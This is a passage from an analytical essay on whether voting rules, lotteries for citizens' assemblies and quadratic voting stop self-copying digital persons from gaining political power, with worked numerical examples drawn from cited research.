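min(1, 1/2 + *c* × (1/*b* + 1/(*b* + 1) + … + 1/(*a* − 1))).

With large numbers of votes, the sum in brackets is close to the natural logarithm of *a*/*b*, so A's chance depends on the ratio of the votes rather than the size of the lead. At *c* = 0.15, a result of 200 to 100 gives A only a 60% chance under the group rule, although A would be certain to win under the individual rule. With ten times as many votes split the same way, A's lead would be ten times as large, but its chance would stay about the same.

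The group rule does not approach majority rule in large electorates. Suppose *c* is 0.1 and each voter supports A with some probability between one-third and two-thirds. As the electorate grows, the rule selects the minority's option at least 40% of the time. Wagman (2009) gives the full proof in *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions*. If the vote splits exactly two to one, the formula gives the minority a 43% chance of winning. The larger side is certain to win only if it leads by about 148 to 1.

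The group rule suits a lineage better than the individual rule. Suppose Ada's lineage already has 1,000 members and each would value winning at 1. Under the individual rule, one more copy could raise their chance of winning by 0.15, which is worth 150 to the lineage, for a cost of 0.15. Strangers might struggle to agree on how to share that cost and to trust each other to pay, but Ada can decide how to share it before she copies herself, and each copy will remember the arrangement. Other people who want the same result could also contribute.

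The following table gives the chance that Ada's lineage gets its way if the other 1,000 people all oppose it.

| Rule | 1 member | 1,000 members | 9,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, with a coin toss for ties | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Unanimity rule | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Individual rule, *c* = 0.15 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Group rule, *c* = 0.15 | 0% | 50% | 83% |

Both of Wagman and Conitzer's rules still let 9,000 Adas dominate. The rules make it not worthwhile to create copies just for their votes, but they still count copies that exist for other reasons.

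### When copies pay for themselves

Unlike a false name, a copy can work as well as vote. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an uploaded contract lawyer considering whether to make a copy. The copy could practise law at once, and might earn enough to repay a loan for its hardware and still find life worth living. The net cost of an extra vote is the cost of the copy minus what it pays back, which could be zero or less.

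If the cost *c* is zero, both formulas give a 50% chance however large the lead, as the unanimity rule does. If *c* is negative, Ada would make copies even if they had no votes, so no voting rule could remove her reason to copy.

Hanson expects that some uploads would keep copying themselves until wages fell to the lowest any of them would accept. One more copy would then roughly break even, so its vote would cost almost nothing. A competitive labour market would therefore push *c* towards zero.

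The state could raise *c* again by charging a fee for each copy. But because *c* is measured as a fraction of what the voter stands to gain, the fee deters people less the more they would gain. A $10,000 fee makes *c* 0.01 for someone who would gain $1 million from winning, and 0.00001 for someone who would gain $1 billion. To deter both, the individual rule has to use the smaller figure, so an option would need a lead of 50,000 votes to be certain of winning. If a copy votes in 100 equally important elections, the fee per election is also only a hundredth as large.

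*False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends its approach to arbitrary costs, so that one extra identity may cost more than another. The extension would help if hardware prices varied, but not if copies were free.

Who pays the fee also matters. Wagman and Conitzer give every real voter one free vote, and they note that no rule can guarantee participation if the first vote costs anything. If copies are persons, each copy's only vote is its first, so charging copies at the polling station would give some of them a reason not to vote. Charging Ada when she makes the copies would avoid this, but the fee would deter a rich maker less than a poor one.

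### Do the results apply to real copies?

The mathematics of the impossibility results applies unchanged to real copies if the copies vote as their maker does and the rule has no information about voters' lineages. In the proof about duplicate ballots, only the reason for the first step changes. Ada likes the original result at least as much as the new one because otherwise she could gain by making a copy.

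The proof requires copies that reliably agree with their maker. If a copy agrees with Ada only six times in ten, she cannot be sure that making it will help her. A rule might then prevent copying from helping her on average, even if it does not ignore every duplicate ballot.

Real copies, unlike false names, lose something when a rule ignores duplicate ballots. But the rule treats them no worse than other people, since it would also ignore the ballots of 998 villagers who had never copied themselves but happened to agree with a neighbour.

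### Three ways out

The impossibility results depend on three conditions: nobody can tell which voters are copies, extra votes are free, and each new ballot counts as much as any other. Relaxing any one of them allows better rules.

**Knowing who is a copy.** If officials know each voter's lineage, the rule can discount extra ballots from the same lineage without discounting those of unrelated voters. Officials may not need to check everyone. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, works out how few identity checks are enough to remove the incentive to use false names. For example, if A leads B by 600 votes to 400, officials need to check only 401 of A's voters. If all 401 are different people, A has more real supporters than B could have. If some don't respond, officials discard those ballots and begin again with the rest.

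A check on real copies has to establish each voter's lineage as well as identity. If 1,001 Adas outvoted 1,000 other people, officials would have to ask for 1,001 voters from different lineages. Society would then have to decide how much of a vote each Ada should keep.

Some familiar defences against false names would fail against copies. A CAPTCHA is meant to be easy for humans and hard for computers, so it would not work in an electorate that includes digital persons. Conitzer and Yokoo describe experiments with memory tests that people should be able to pass once but not twice, because memories of the first attempt would confuse them. A copy restored from a backup made before the first attempt would not have those memories.

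They also discuss looking for suspicious patterns in social networks. One person's fake accounts tend to connect to everyone else only through that person's real account, because strangers reject their friend requests. But Ada's copies remember her friends and can make new friends, so their connections might soon look like anyone else's.

Officials could instead look for minds that resemble each other, but they would miss some copies and mistake some separate individuals for copies. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) examines a similar problem in paying people who supply data, where one supplier can pose as several by submitting near-duplicates. If the system fails to group the duplicates, the cheat profits. If it groups unrelated suppliers, honest people receive the wrong payment. One poorly tuned similarity test was worse than no defence. In an election,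 such a test could treat two strangers who think alike as copies and take away part of their votes.

It may be enough to know that mistakes are unlikely to have changed the result. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* examines statistical ways to judge whether the right option won, given that some false names will get through. It models each voter as independently drawing a number of identities from a known kind of distribution. That model might suit a population in which many people make a few copies each, but a single maker with a million copies could easily invalidate the calculation.

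If copying carries a fee, officials don't need to identify copies at the ballot box, but they must detect copying when it happens. Otherwise makers will avoid the fee by copying in secret. To deter copying, the fee must also exceed the value of the copies' votes plus any other profit they bring their maker.

A rule can attach votes to something that copying does not multiply, such as company shares. If each share carries one vote and Ada divides her 100 shares among 9,000 copies, her lineage still has 100 votes. Nobody has to know which shareholders are copies, because a copy brings no new shares. The rule works only if every share carries the same weight. Where large holders get fewer votes per share, dividing a holding can increase its total votes, as *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows for digital tokens. The rule also gives no vote to a villager who owns no shares.

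## Does choosing by lot stop copying from paying?

A lottery can choose decision-makers without an election that a lineage could win. But if each person has one ticket, each copy gives its lineage another ticket. On a panel of 100 drawn from the whole population, Ada's lineage expects 0.1 seats when she is alone, 50 when it has 1,000 members and 90 when it has 9,000. Its expected share of seats is the same as its share of votes under one vote per head.

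*Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) presents this proportionality as an advantage of sortition. A group with x% of the population gets x% of the seats on average, and on a large panel its actual share will probably be close to that. This helps minorities whose participation in electoral politics is often in doubt. It helps a lineage in the same way, but a lineage can raise x by making more copies of itself.

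### How organisers choose a citizens' assembly

Sortition, or choosing by lot, dates back to Athens in the fifth century BC. Its best-known modern form is the citizens' assembly, whose randomly selected members learn about a policy question from experts, discuss it and make recommendations. Flanigan and colleagues mention an Irish assembly that led to the legalisation of abortion in 2018, and a permanent chamber that the German-speaking community of Belgium founded in 2019. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) lists more recent assemblies on food waste for the European Commission, climate policy in the Netherlands and drug use in Ireland.

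Organisers usually work in four steps:

1. They send invitations to a random sample of the population.
2. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers. Typically only 2% to 5% of people are willing.
3. The organisers set quotas, which are minimum and maximum numbers of panellists with particular traits. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, give the example of a 100-seat panel that must have exactly 50 women and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree.
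4. A computer program, the selection algorithm, randomly picks a panel that meets all the quotas.

One of the 86 real lotteries that de Azevedo and Gölz study filled 110 seats from 1,727 volunteers, with quotas on seven traits.

Quotas correct for some groups volunteering more than others. They don't stop a lineage from gaining seats as it grows, because organisers normally base them on each group's share of the population. A quota for digital minds would give them at most one seat out of 100 while Ada was alone, and about 90 once there were 9,000 of her.

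### What a lottery changes

Sortition can still affect how much Ada gains from her extra members, depending on how many people the lottery picks. At one extreme, a single randomly drawn ballot decides, as in the system Saunders describes. The table gives the chance that Ada's lineage gets its way if all 1,000 other people oppose it.

| Rule | 500 Adas (one-third of the population) | 2,000 Adas (two-thirds) |
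|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of everyone | 0% | 100% |
| Majority vote on a 101-seat panel | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| Majority vote on an 11-seat panel | about 12% | about 88% |
| One randomly drawn ballot | 33% | 67% |

A 101-seat panel behaves almost exactly like the whole electorate. With a third of the population, the lineage would get about 34 seats on average, give or take four or five, and it needs 51 for a majority. A larger panel represents the population better, but it is also more likely to give full control to a lineage with more than half the population.

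The single ballot has no such threshold. Suppose winning is worth $1 million to Ada. Her first copy raises her chance of winning by about 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1,000. Growing from 1,000 to 1,001 members is worth $250, and from 9,000 to 9,001 only $10. Under majority rule, with ties settled by a coin toss, growing from 1,000 to 1,001 is worth $500,000 because it turns a tie into a certain win.

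Even so, every extra copy improves Ada's chance under the single ballot. Her first few hundred copies help her more than they would under majority rule, where they could not outvote 1,000 united opponents. If copies earn enough to pay for themselves, as Hanson expects, she has no reason to stop making them.

The single ballot does give everyone else some protection. If officials draw a new ballot for each decision, the 1,000 others still win about one decision in ten against 9,000 Adas. They would never win under majority rule or on a large panel that voted by majority.

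When a group chooses by lot, very unpopular options sometimes win. If 1,000 people want peace and one wants war, drawing one ballot at random gives war a chance of about 0.1%. That risk may be tolerable when a town chooses a festival theme, but not when a country decides whether to attack its neighbour. Officials could keep some options off the ballot, but they would then need another rule for deciding which ones to exclude.

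### One ticket per lineage

The lottery can remove the advantage of copying by giving each lineage one ticket. Officials draw 100 different lineages, then draw one member from each. With 1,001 lineages, Ada's has about a 10% chance of a seat, however many members it has, and it can never hold more than one.

| Members of Ada's lineage | One ticket per person: lineage's expected seats | One ticket per person: anyone's chance of a seat | One ticket per lineage: lineage's expected seats | One ticket per lineage: each Ada's chance | One ticket per lineage: anyone else's chance |
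|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 in 20 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 9,000 | 90 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 10 |

If each person gets one ticket, Ada's copying cuts everyone else's chance of a seat from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. If each lineage gets one ticket instead, everyone else keeps their 1 in 10 chance, and each of the 9,000 Adas has one nine-thousandth of that chance.

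How much an individual Ada loses depends on whether the copies still agree. While they all think alike, any Ada on the panel will say what the others would have said. If they later divide 6,000 to 3,000, a randomly drawn Ada will belong to the larger side two-thirds of the time. The minority of 3,000 can get onto the panel only through that draw, even though it outnumbers all the non-copying people three to one.

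Organisers already run two-stage lotteries for practical reasons. In Germany, for example, municipalities hold residents' contact details, so organisers first select cities and then people within them. *City Sampling for Citizens’ Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, develops algorithms that limit the number of cities but keep each resident's chance of selection equal. If a city of 100,000 and a town of 10,000 were equally likely to be drawn and each supplied 50 people, a resident of the town would have ten times the chance of a resident of the city. Making the city ten times as likely to be drawn would remove the difference. A lottery over lineages deliberately keeps this kind of difference, because weighting lineages by size would reward copying.

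The lineage lottery also works only if officials know who belongs to which lineage. Ada could regain her advantage by passing off copies as unrelated newcomers, each with its own ticket. If she succeeded with nine copies, her expected seats would rise from 0.1 to 1.

### Flooding the pool

We have assumed so far that everyone drawn agrees to serve. In practice, most people decline, which makes an ordinary lottery much easier for a lineage to capture.

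Suppose organisers invite the whole population to apply for a 20-seat panel. Of the 1,000 people who never copy, 40 volunteer (4%). Ada's lineage has only 100 members, 9% of the population, but all of them volunteer. A plain draw from this pool of 140 gives the lineage about 14 of the 20 seats. The lineage would need 1,001 members to outvote the others in an election, but it needs only 41 volunteers to outnumber them in the pool.

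Flanigan and colleagues' 2020 algorithm corrects for uneven volunteering by giving each volunteer a weight of 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that this person would accept an invitation. An Ada who always accepts has a weight of 1, while someone with a 4% chance of accepting has a weight of 25. The 40 other volunteers then have a total weight of 1,000, against 100 for the Adas. The Adas' expected share is therefore 1.8 of the 20 seats, equal to their 9% share of the population.

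The correction therefore cancels the effect of flooding but not of copying. Flanigan and colleagues prove that, if enough invitations are sent and some other conditions hold, everyone in the population has a chance of being chosen that is at least close to *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of seats and *n* is the size of the population. If Ada makes more copies, *n* grows and each new copy gets this guarantee too.

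Organisers also can't observe *q* directly, so they have to estimate it. The 2020 method compares volunteers' traits with survey data on the general population. A survey from before Ada copied herself would contain almost no one like her. If organisers assumed that Adas volunteer at the usual 4% rate, all the weights would be equal and the lineage would still take 14 seats.

A lineage may have another advantage after the draw. Gambhir and colleagues note that some panellists drop out on or around the first day. Adas might drop out less often than others, because a sister copy could take over their work or look after their children. If a 100-seat panel starts with 50 Adas and 50 others, and only five of the others drop out, the Adas have a majority.

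### Lying to fit a quota

Quotas create a different opportunity for manipulation, because organisers often have to rely on what volunteers say about themselves. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a ten-seat panel on climate policy. In the population, 80% are more concerned about climate change and 20% are less concerned, so the quotas reserve eight seats for the more concerned and two for the less concerned. But of the 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and only four are less concerned.

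A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8 in 96 chance of a seat, about 8%. By claiming to be less concerned, the same person would be one of five people competing for two seats, a 40% chance. Nobody can check an opinion, and volunteers can easily guess that people who care less about the climate are less likely to volunteer.

A lineage can exploit this better than strangers can. Suppose 16 of the 96 are Adas. If they all tell the truth, they expect 1.3 seats. If they all lie, they crowd into the smaller group and expect 1.6. Their best plan is for six to lie and ten to tell the truth, which raises the expected number to about 2.1. Strangers would struggle to agree on who should lie, but Ada can assign the roles when she makes the copies.

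Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, report anecdotes from organisers that people misreport their traits, usually by claiming to belong to more marginalised groups, and especially when the claim is hard to check. These people seem to act alone, but copies would find it much easier to coordinate their lies.

Copies might not have to lie. If few volunteers come from rural areas, some of the Adas could move to a village. If few volunteers left school early, a new Ada could choose not to get qualifications. Stricter checks would catch false claims but not copies who had acquired the right traits.

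### How far better algorithms help

No algorithm can remove the incentive to lie if it has to meet quotas from an unrepresentative pool. As long as rare kinds of volunteers are more likely to be chosen, others will gain by posing as them. Researchers therefore study how far an algorithm can reduce that gain.

*Leximin*, a widely used algorithm, first raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Flanigan and colleagues show that raising the lowest chances first can let a single volunteer guarantee themselves a seat by lying.

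Suppose half the panel must live in town and half must have degrees. The pool contains town graduates, rural non-graduates and a great many town non-graduates, but no rural graduates. The quotas require one rural graduate for each town non-graduate on the panel, so no town non-graduate can serve. If one town non-graduate falsely claims to be a rural graduate, every panel that includes the liar has room for one honest town non-graduate. Leximin therefore puts the liar on every panel, because that gives the honest town non-graduates the best possible chance of serving.

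In the same kind of pool, each member of a coalition of liars can be certain of a seat until the coalition holds almost half the panel. A lineage could therefore take 49 of 100 seats with 49 members. Such a pool is a worst case, but Leximin also remained highly manipulable in tests on eight real datasets, even with each pool enlarged to at least 100 volunteers per seat. One effective strategy was to claim the most under-represented value of every trait.

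Other algorithms limit the gain from lying. In the table below, *n* is the size of the pool, *k* is the number of seats and *c* is the number of liars working together. "Order *k*/*n*" means at most some constant times *k*/*n*, so doubling the pool halves the limit.

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Most that lying can add to a liar's chance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Raises the lowest chances | Up to certainty | Easy to manipulate |
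| Minimax | Lowers the highest chance | Order *k*/*n* | Often gives some volunteers no chance |
| Goldilocks | Balances the highest and lowest chances | Order √*c*/*n* | Needs every group in the pool to be large |
| MaxEntropy | Picks any panel that meets the quotas with equal probability | Order *k*/*n* | Can leave some volunteers with very low chances |

Flanigan and colleagues prove that no algorithm of the type they study can do better than order *k*/*n* in general. Minimax achieves this bound, but in each of the eight datasets it gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection.

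Baharav and Flanigan designed Goldilocks to avoid both very high and very low chances of selection. It minimises the sum of two ratios: the highest chance divided by the average, and the average divided by the lowest. In seven of nine real datasets, its highest and lowest chances were each within 10% of the best any algorithm could achieve for that measure alone.

Its guarantee limits each member's gain to order √*c*/*n*, so a coalition four times as large can add only twice as much to each member's chance. This is less reassuring about a lineage, which benefits from its total number of seats. The total gain across *c* members can reach order *c*√*c*/*n*, so quadrupling the number of liars multiplies the limit on the lineage's total gain by eight.

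De Azevedo and Gölz's MaxEntropy gives the same result as drawing *k* volunteers at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel meets them all, although the program uses a much faster method. It could produce a panel in 78 of the 86 real lotteries.

MaxEntropy's guarantee against lying is weaker than "order *k*/*n*" suggests. The proof limits anyone's chance of selection to *k*/(κ^*k* × *n*), where κ is roughly the smallest share of the pool held by any group needed to fill a panel. For 20 seats and κ = 0.4, this limit falls below 100% only if the pool has more than about 1.8 billion volunteers. It may do much better in practice, but the experiments measured fairness and diversity rather than manipulation.

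All three guarantees also require groups in the pool to be large compared with the number of liars. For Goldilocks, the smallest group must outnumber the liars by at least the number of seats. If the smallest group has 150 members and the panel has 100 seats, the guarantee holds only if there are at most 50 liars.

De Azevedo and Gölz show that without such a condition, a volunteer can greatly improve their chance of a seat by lying about their traits. Suppose 99 of 100 seats must go to urban residents, and the pool has 100 urban and 900 rural volunteers. An urban volunteer has a 99% chance of a seat and a rural one about 0.1%. A rural volunteer who claims to be urban raises their chance to 98% under any selection algorithm that treats people with the same traits alike.

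All these guarantees assume a fixed pool, in which liars can change their answers but cannot add members. When the researchers tested larger pools, they duplicated every volunteer the same number of times, so each group kept its share. A lineage that copied itself while others did not would increase its share.

Suppose 1,000 volunteers, including ten Adas, apply for a 100-seat panel without quotas. Each volunteer has a 10% chance of a seat, so the Adas expect one seat between them. If Ada adds 1,000 copies, each volunteer's chance falls to 5%, but the Adas now expect about 50 seats. By the usual measure, the lottery has become twice as hard to manipulate, because *k*/*n*, the ratio of seats to volunteers, has halved. A guarantee against lying would not cover this case even if it allowed for a growing pool, because the copies have told no lies.

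### Lotteries weighted by holdings

Another kind of lottery gives people tickets for the things they own. The cryptocurrency Algorand uses one to choose the committees that agree on which transactions are valid. This protects the committees from people who use false names to get more tickets.

Algorand's *cryptographic sortition* treats each unit of currency as a separate lottery ticket. If there are one million units and a committee should have about 100 places, each unit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a place. If Ada owns 45,000 units, she wins 4.5 places on average. If she gives five units to each of her 9,000 copies, each copy wins 1/2,000 of a place on average, and together they still win 4.5.

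The whole distribution stays the same, not only the average. The number of places that *w* units win follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *w* tosses of a biased coin. The distribution of heads is the same whether one person tosses the coin 45,000 times or 9,000 people toss it five times each.

This works because one account can win several places. If each account could win only one, Ada would expect slightly less than one place with a single account, but about 4.5 after dividing her money among the copies.

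In Algorand, users run the lottery on their own computers. Each user combines a secret key with a public random number to calculate how many places they have won and to produce a proof that others can check. Users must choose their keys well before the random number exists, because otherwise they could try different keys until one won.

A lottery over persons similarly needs to close its register before the draw. Otherwise, if each person's registration number determined whether they won, Ada could keep registering new copies until one had a winning number. Closing the register does nothing about copies she made earlier.

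A lottery weighted by holdings does not reward copying itself, but people no longer have equal chances. Someone with 45,000 units can expect 45,000 times as many places as someone with one unit, and someone with none can never serve.

### Is an equal chance an equal say?

The political theorists Alexander Guerrero and Hélène Landemore argue for giving lawmaking power to assemblies chosen by lot. Claudio López-Guerra's "enfranchisement lottery" would give the vote in each election to a random sample of the public, who would learn about the choices before voting. If each person had one ticket, copying would have the same effect here as it does for a panel, and 9,000 Adas would expect nine-tenths of the votes.

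Some arithmetic supports Jakobi's claim that an equal chance of selection is as egalitarian as an equal vote. In a population of 10,000, each voter has one ten-thousandth of the votes. In a lottery for 100 seats, each person has a 1 in 100 chance of holding one-hundredth of the power, which also averages one ten-thousandth. The lottery gives each person a small chance of a larger influence instead of a guaranteed tiny one. Flanigan and colleagues also describe equal chances of selection as assuring each person an equal say.

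Lots may also keep bad reasons out of politics. De Azevedo and Gölz cite the philosophers Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone, who value random choice because it prevents illicit influence over the decision. An unpredictable draw also makes bribery harder, since nobody knows whom to bribe beforehand. But Ada doesn't need to know who will win if she can copy herself and fill the lottery with her own tickets.

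Critics can object that an equal chance of power is not the same as power. After the draw, 100 people decide, and the other 9,900 have no say and cannot vote the panel out. Frequent draws help only in a small population. If a new panel of 100 were drawn every year, a person would serve about once a century in a population of 10,000, but only about once every 500,000 years in a country of 50 million.

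Random ballot answers part of this objection, since everyone still casts a vote and any vote might decide the outcome. It also prevents domination better than a panel that votes by majority, because a minority wins some of the time. If 90 of the panel's 100 members are Adas, the other ten can speak but will lose every vote on which the Adas agree. The discussion may suffer too, since the panel contains at most 11 lineages.

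Even if equal chances are enough for political equality, we still have to decide who should have them. If each person gets one ticket, Ada and each of her copies have the same chance as their neighbours, but Ada can gain power by making more copies. Giving one ticket to each lineage prevents this, but then the individual Adas no longer have the same chance as everyone else.

A defender of the lineage lottery might say that Ada chose to divide her 1 in 10 chance, but this argument weakens as the copies become less alike. With one new panel a year, her lineage would hold one of the 100 seats about once a decade, even though it made up 90% of the population. Each Ada would wait 90,000 years on average for her turn.

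## Does quadratic voting stop copying from paying?

Unlike a majority vote or a lottery, quadratic voting takes account of how much each voter cares. It lets people cast several votes on the questions that matter most to them, but *v* votes cost *v*² credits, so ten votes cost 100 times as much as one.

Under quadratic voting, a single buyer pays a million credits for 1,000 votes, but 1,000 copies who each buy one vote pay only 1,000 credits in total. A lineage can therefore avoid the steep price by copying itself if each copy pays separately, but not if the lineage pays as a whole.

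### Why the price is squared

One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, three cost 9 and four cost 16, so the first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. A voter keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to her. Since each vote costs 2 credits more than the last, someone who cares twice as much will buy about twice as many.

Let *p* be how much one more vote raises the chance of winning, and *u* what winning is worth to the voter. Buying *v* votes costs *v*² and brings an expected benefit of *puv*, so the voter does best by buying *pu*/2 votes. If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

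In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) give an example in which 30 people pay for votes in dollars, and each person expects one vote to have a 1 in 100 chance of changing the result.

| Group of ten | Effect of the project on each member | Votes each member buys | Cost to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anne and nine like her | gains $1,600 | 8 for | $64 |
| Bruce and nine like him | loses $800 | 4 against | $16 |
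| Carla and nine like her | loses $400 | 2 against | $4 |

The project passes by 80 votes to 60. Majority rule would reject it by 20 to 10, even though the winners gain $16,000 in total and the losers lose $12,000.

Other prices would not give this result. If *v* votes cost *v* to the power *a*, people would buy votes in proportion to *u* raised to the power 1/(*a* − 1). Someone who cares ten times as much as her neighbour would buy 100 times as many votes at *a* = 1.5, ten times as many at *a* = 2, and about three times as many at *a* = 3. When *a* is close to 1, the person who cares most decides the outcome, and when *a* is very large, everybody buys one vote, as in an ordinary election. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that a quadratic price is the only one under which the option with the greater total value always wins.

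### What the proof assumes

The proof covers decisions between two options. It assumes that all voters agree on *p*, that society has shared out the credits fairly, and that people value credits they save for later votes.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, drop the assumption that voters agree on *p* and let each voter choose their best response to the others. Voters know their own gain or loss but not anyone else's. The model draws these gains and losses independently from the same known, bounded distribution. Under these conditions, the expected loss from wrong decisions, as a share of what is at stake, shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

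The difficult part of the proof concerns extremists. When one side is clearly ahead, most people buy very few votes, because their votes are unlikely to matter. A single extremist on the other side could then afford enough votes to win. Lalley and Weyl show that this remains possible in an electorate of any size, but that the chance that such a person is present falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters.

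This reassurance depends on voters' views being drawn independently, so copying undermines it. Two voters with nearly the most extreme views possible are unlikely to turn up by chance in a small town, but an extremist can immediately create a second by copying herself. Lalley and Weyl also advise against using quadratic voting for high-stakes politics without more small-scale experiments.

### Paying with money or with credits

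In Posner and Weyl's main proposal, people buy votes with money, and the state divides the proceeds equally among all voters. They argue that the squared price protects the poor from the rich. If 1,000 poor people buy one vote each for $1, a rich person has to spend more than $1 million to outvote them. But a rich person with 1,000 loyal copies could outvote them for little more than $1,000, because each copy would need to buy only slightly more than one vote.

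Posner and Weyl recognise the danger of proxies and would keep it illegal to pay someone else to buy votes on one's behalf. It is harder to prohibit a loyal copy from buying votes for her original, because she is a voter in her own right and may need no payment.

The refunds also give large lineages an advantage. If Ada's lineage has 9,000 of the 10,000 people, it gets back 90 cents of every dollar its members pay. Members who share their money can therefore buy votes at a tenth of the official price.

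Posner and Weyl argue that existing citizens should welcome new voters under their system because newcomers have to pay for any influence they exert, provided that the newcomers don't share in the revenue. Excluding copies from the revenue would close the refund loophole, but the copies would then pay into a fund that only other people could draw from.

As an alternative, Posner and Weyl suggest giving everyone the same number of artificial credits to divide among several questions, so people who want more influence over one question have to give up some influence over another. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) formalize this approach, which they consider the most practical because wealth no longer buys votes.

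When everyone has the same budget of credits, their votes show which questions matter most to them but not how much they have at stake overall. If there were only one question, everyone would spend their whole budget on it. With 100 credits each, someone whose life depended on the answer would get ten votes, the same as someone who barely cared.

### When extra copies should count

Quadratic voting is meant to favour the side with more at stake in total, so a group's influence should grow with each additional member who has something to lose. Suppose the town considers switching off its computing centre at night. Each of 9,000 Adas would lose as much from this as each of the 1,000 other residents would gain from the quiet. Together, the Adas have nine times as much at stake as the other residents, and they buy nine times as many votes if everyone pays in money and considers only their own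 interests.

The rule still differs from one vote per head. If each Ada would lose only a tenth as much as each other resident would gain, the 9,000 Adas together have as much at stake as 900 other residents. They therefore lose to the other 1,000 despite being 90% of the population, and would need more than 10,000 members to win. Copying increases a lineage's influence under this rule too, but only to the extent that the copies have interests of their own.

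It is less obvious that copies' preferences should be added together when they all want something for the same person. A public contract might pay only the original Ada, though every copy wants her to have it as much as she does. Quadratic voting would then count 9,000 strong preferences, even if only one person's life would noticeably improve.

### Three ways to give Ada's lineage a budget

If every voter receives equal credits, officials have to decide what happens to a voter's budget when she copies herself. They could give every copy a new budget, make the copies divide the original one, or charge the lineage for its combined votes as if one voter had bought them all.

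Suppose a full budget is 100 credits and everyone spends all of it on one question. The 1,000 people who never copy have ten votes each, or 10,000 in total. With 9,000 members, Ada's lineage has:

- **A new budget for each copy:** 9,000 × √100 = 90,000 votes.
- **One budget divided among the copies:** 9,000 × √(100/9,000), or about 949 votes.
- **One budget, with the price charged on the lineage's total:** √100 = 10 votes.

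| Members of Ada's lineage | New budget for each copy | One budget, divided | One budget, priced on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 votes (0.1%) | 10 votes (0.1%) | 10 votes (0.1%) |
| 1,000 | 10,000 votes (50%) | 316 votes (3.1%) | 10 votes (0.1%) |
| 9,000 | 90,000 votes (90%) | 949 votes (8.7%) | 10 votes (0.1%) |
| Votes for each of 9,000 Adas | 10 | about 0.1 | about 0.001 |

If each new copy receives its own voting budget, the lineage gets the same shares of the vote as it would under one vote per head. The squared price limits only how many votes each Ada can cast, so the lineage can still gain votes by adding more Adas.

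Dividing one budget helps, but the lineage still gains from copying. One person who spends *w* credits gets √*w* votes. If she divides them equally among *n* copies, each copy gets √(*w*/*n*) votes, and together they have

*n* × √(*w*/*n*) = √*n* × √*w*.

Under quadratic voting, four copies who split one person's credits can cast twice as many votes in total as that person could alone, and 100 copies can cast ten times as many. The credits go further because each extra vote by the same voter takes more credits than the one before, and each copy casts fewer votes than the one person would.

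To win with a divided budget, Ada's lineage needs more members than the square of the number of united opponents. Against 1,000 opponents, it would need more than a million members. That takes 20 doublings, only ten more than it would need for a majority under one vote per head.

As under majority rule, a lineage needs far fewer members to win when the other voters are divided. If each of the 1,000 others tosses a coin and spends 100 credits on the side it picks, the gap between the sides is typically around 316 votes. A lineage of 9,000, with its 949 votes, would then win more than 99% of the time.

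Officials could limit the gain by selling only whole votes. The cheapest vote would then cost one credit, so 100 credits could buy at most 100 votes, one for each of 100 copies. Ada's lineage could still get ten times as many votes as a person who never copied.

### Splitting in blockchain organisations

The same minimum has a worse effect when people hold unequal numbers of credits. Someone with 10,000 credits would have 100 votes alone, but 10,000 votes if she split her credits among 10,000 copies. She would then get one vote per credit, so the squared price would no longer restrain her.

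Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) already have this problem. They run software and manage funds on a blockchain, and holders of their digital tokens vote on proposals. Most DAOs give one vote per token. Some designers have proposed giving a holder of *w* tokens √*w* votes instead, to limit the power of the largest holders. But one person can hold tokens in many accounts, called wallets, under false names.

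*Concave is the New Linear*, by researchers at the company Circle, examines whether the costs of setting up and using wallets could discourage people from splitting their tokens among many wallets. If each additional wallet costs *c* tokens in fees, a wallet holding *x* tokens uses up *x* + *c* tokens and gives √*x* votes. Votes per token are highest when each wallet holds as much as it costs (*x* = *c*). Ignoring any fixed set-up cost, an attacker with *a* tokens then gets about *a*/(2√*c*) votes.

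If *c* is one token, someone with 10,000 tokens can fill 5,000 wallets and cast 5,000 votes, compared with 100 from a single wallet. Someone with a million tokens can cast 500,000. A hundred times the tokens therefore gives a hundred times the votes, though the square-root rule was supposed to allow only ten times as many. Quadrupling the fee would halve both totals, leaving their ratio unchanged.

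The paper proves a similar result for every *concave* rule, meaning that each further token in a wallet adds no more votes than the one before. As long as the rule gives more votes for more tokens and each wallet has a fixed cost, an attacker who splits tokens optimally across wallets ends up with votes that grow in proportion to the tokens.

They also calculated what an attack would have cost in practice. They took the ten most recent completed proposals in each of five DAOs, as of April 2026, and recounted the votes under different rules. The table gives the average cost of matching all the votes that people had cast.

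| DAO | One vote per token | Quadratic voting, with tokens split among wallets |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
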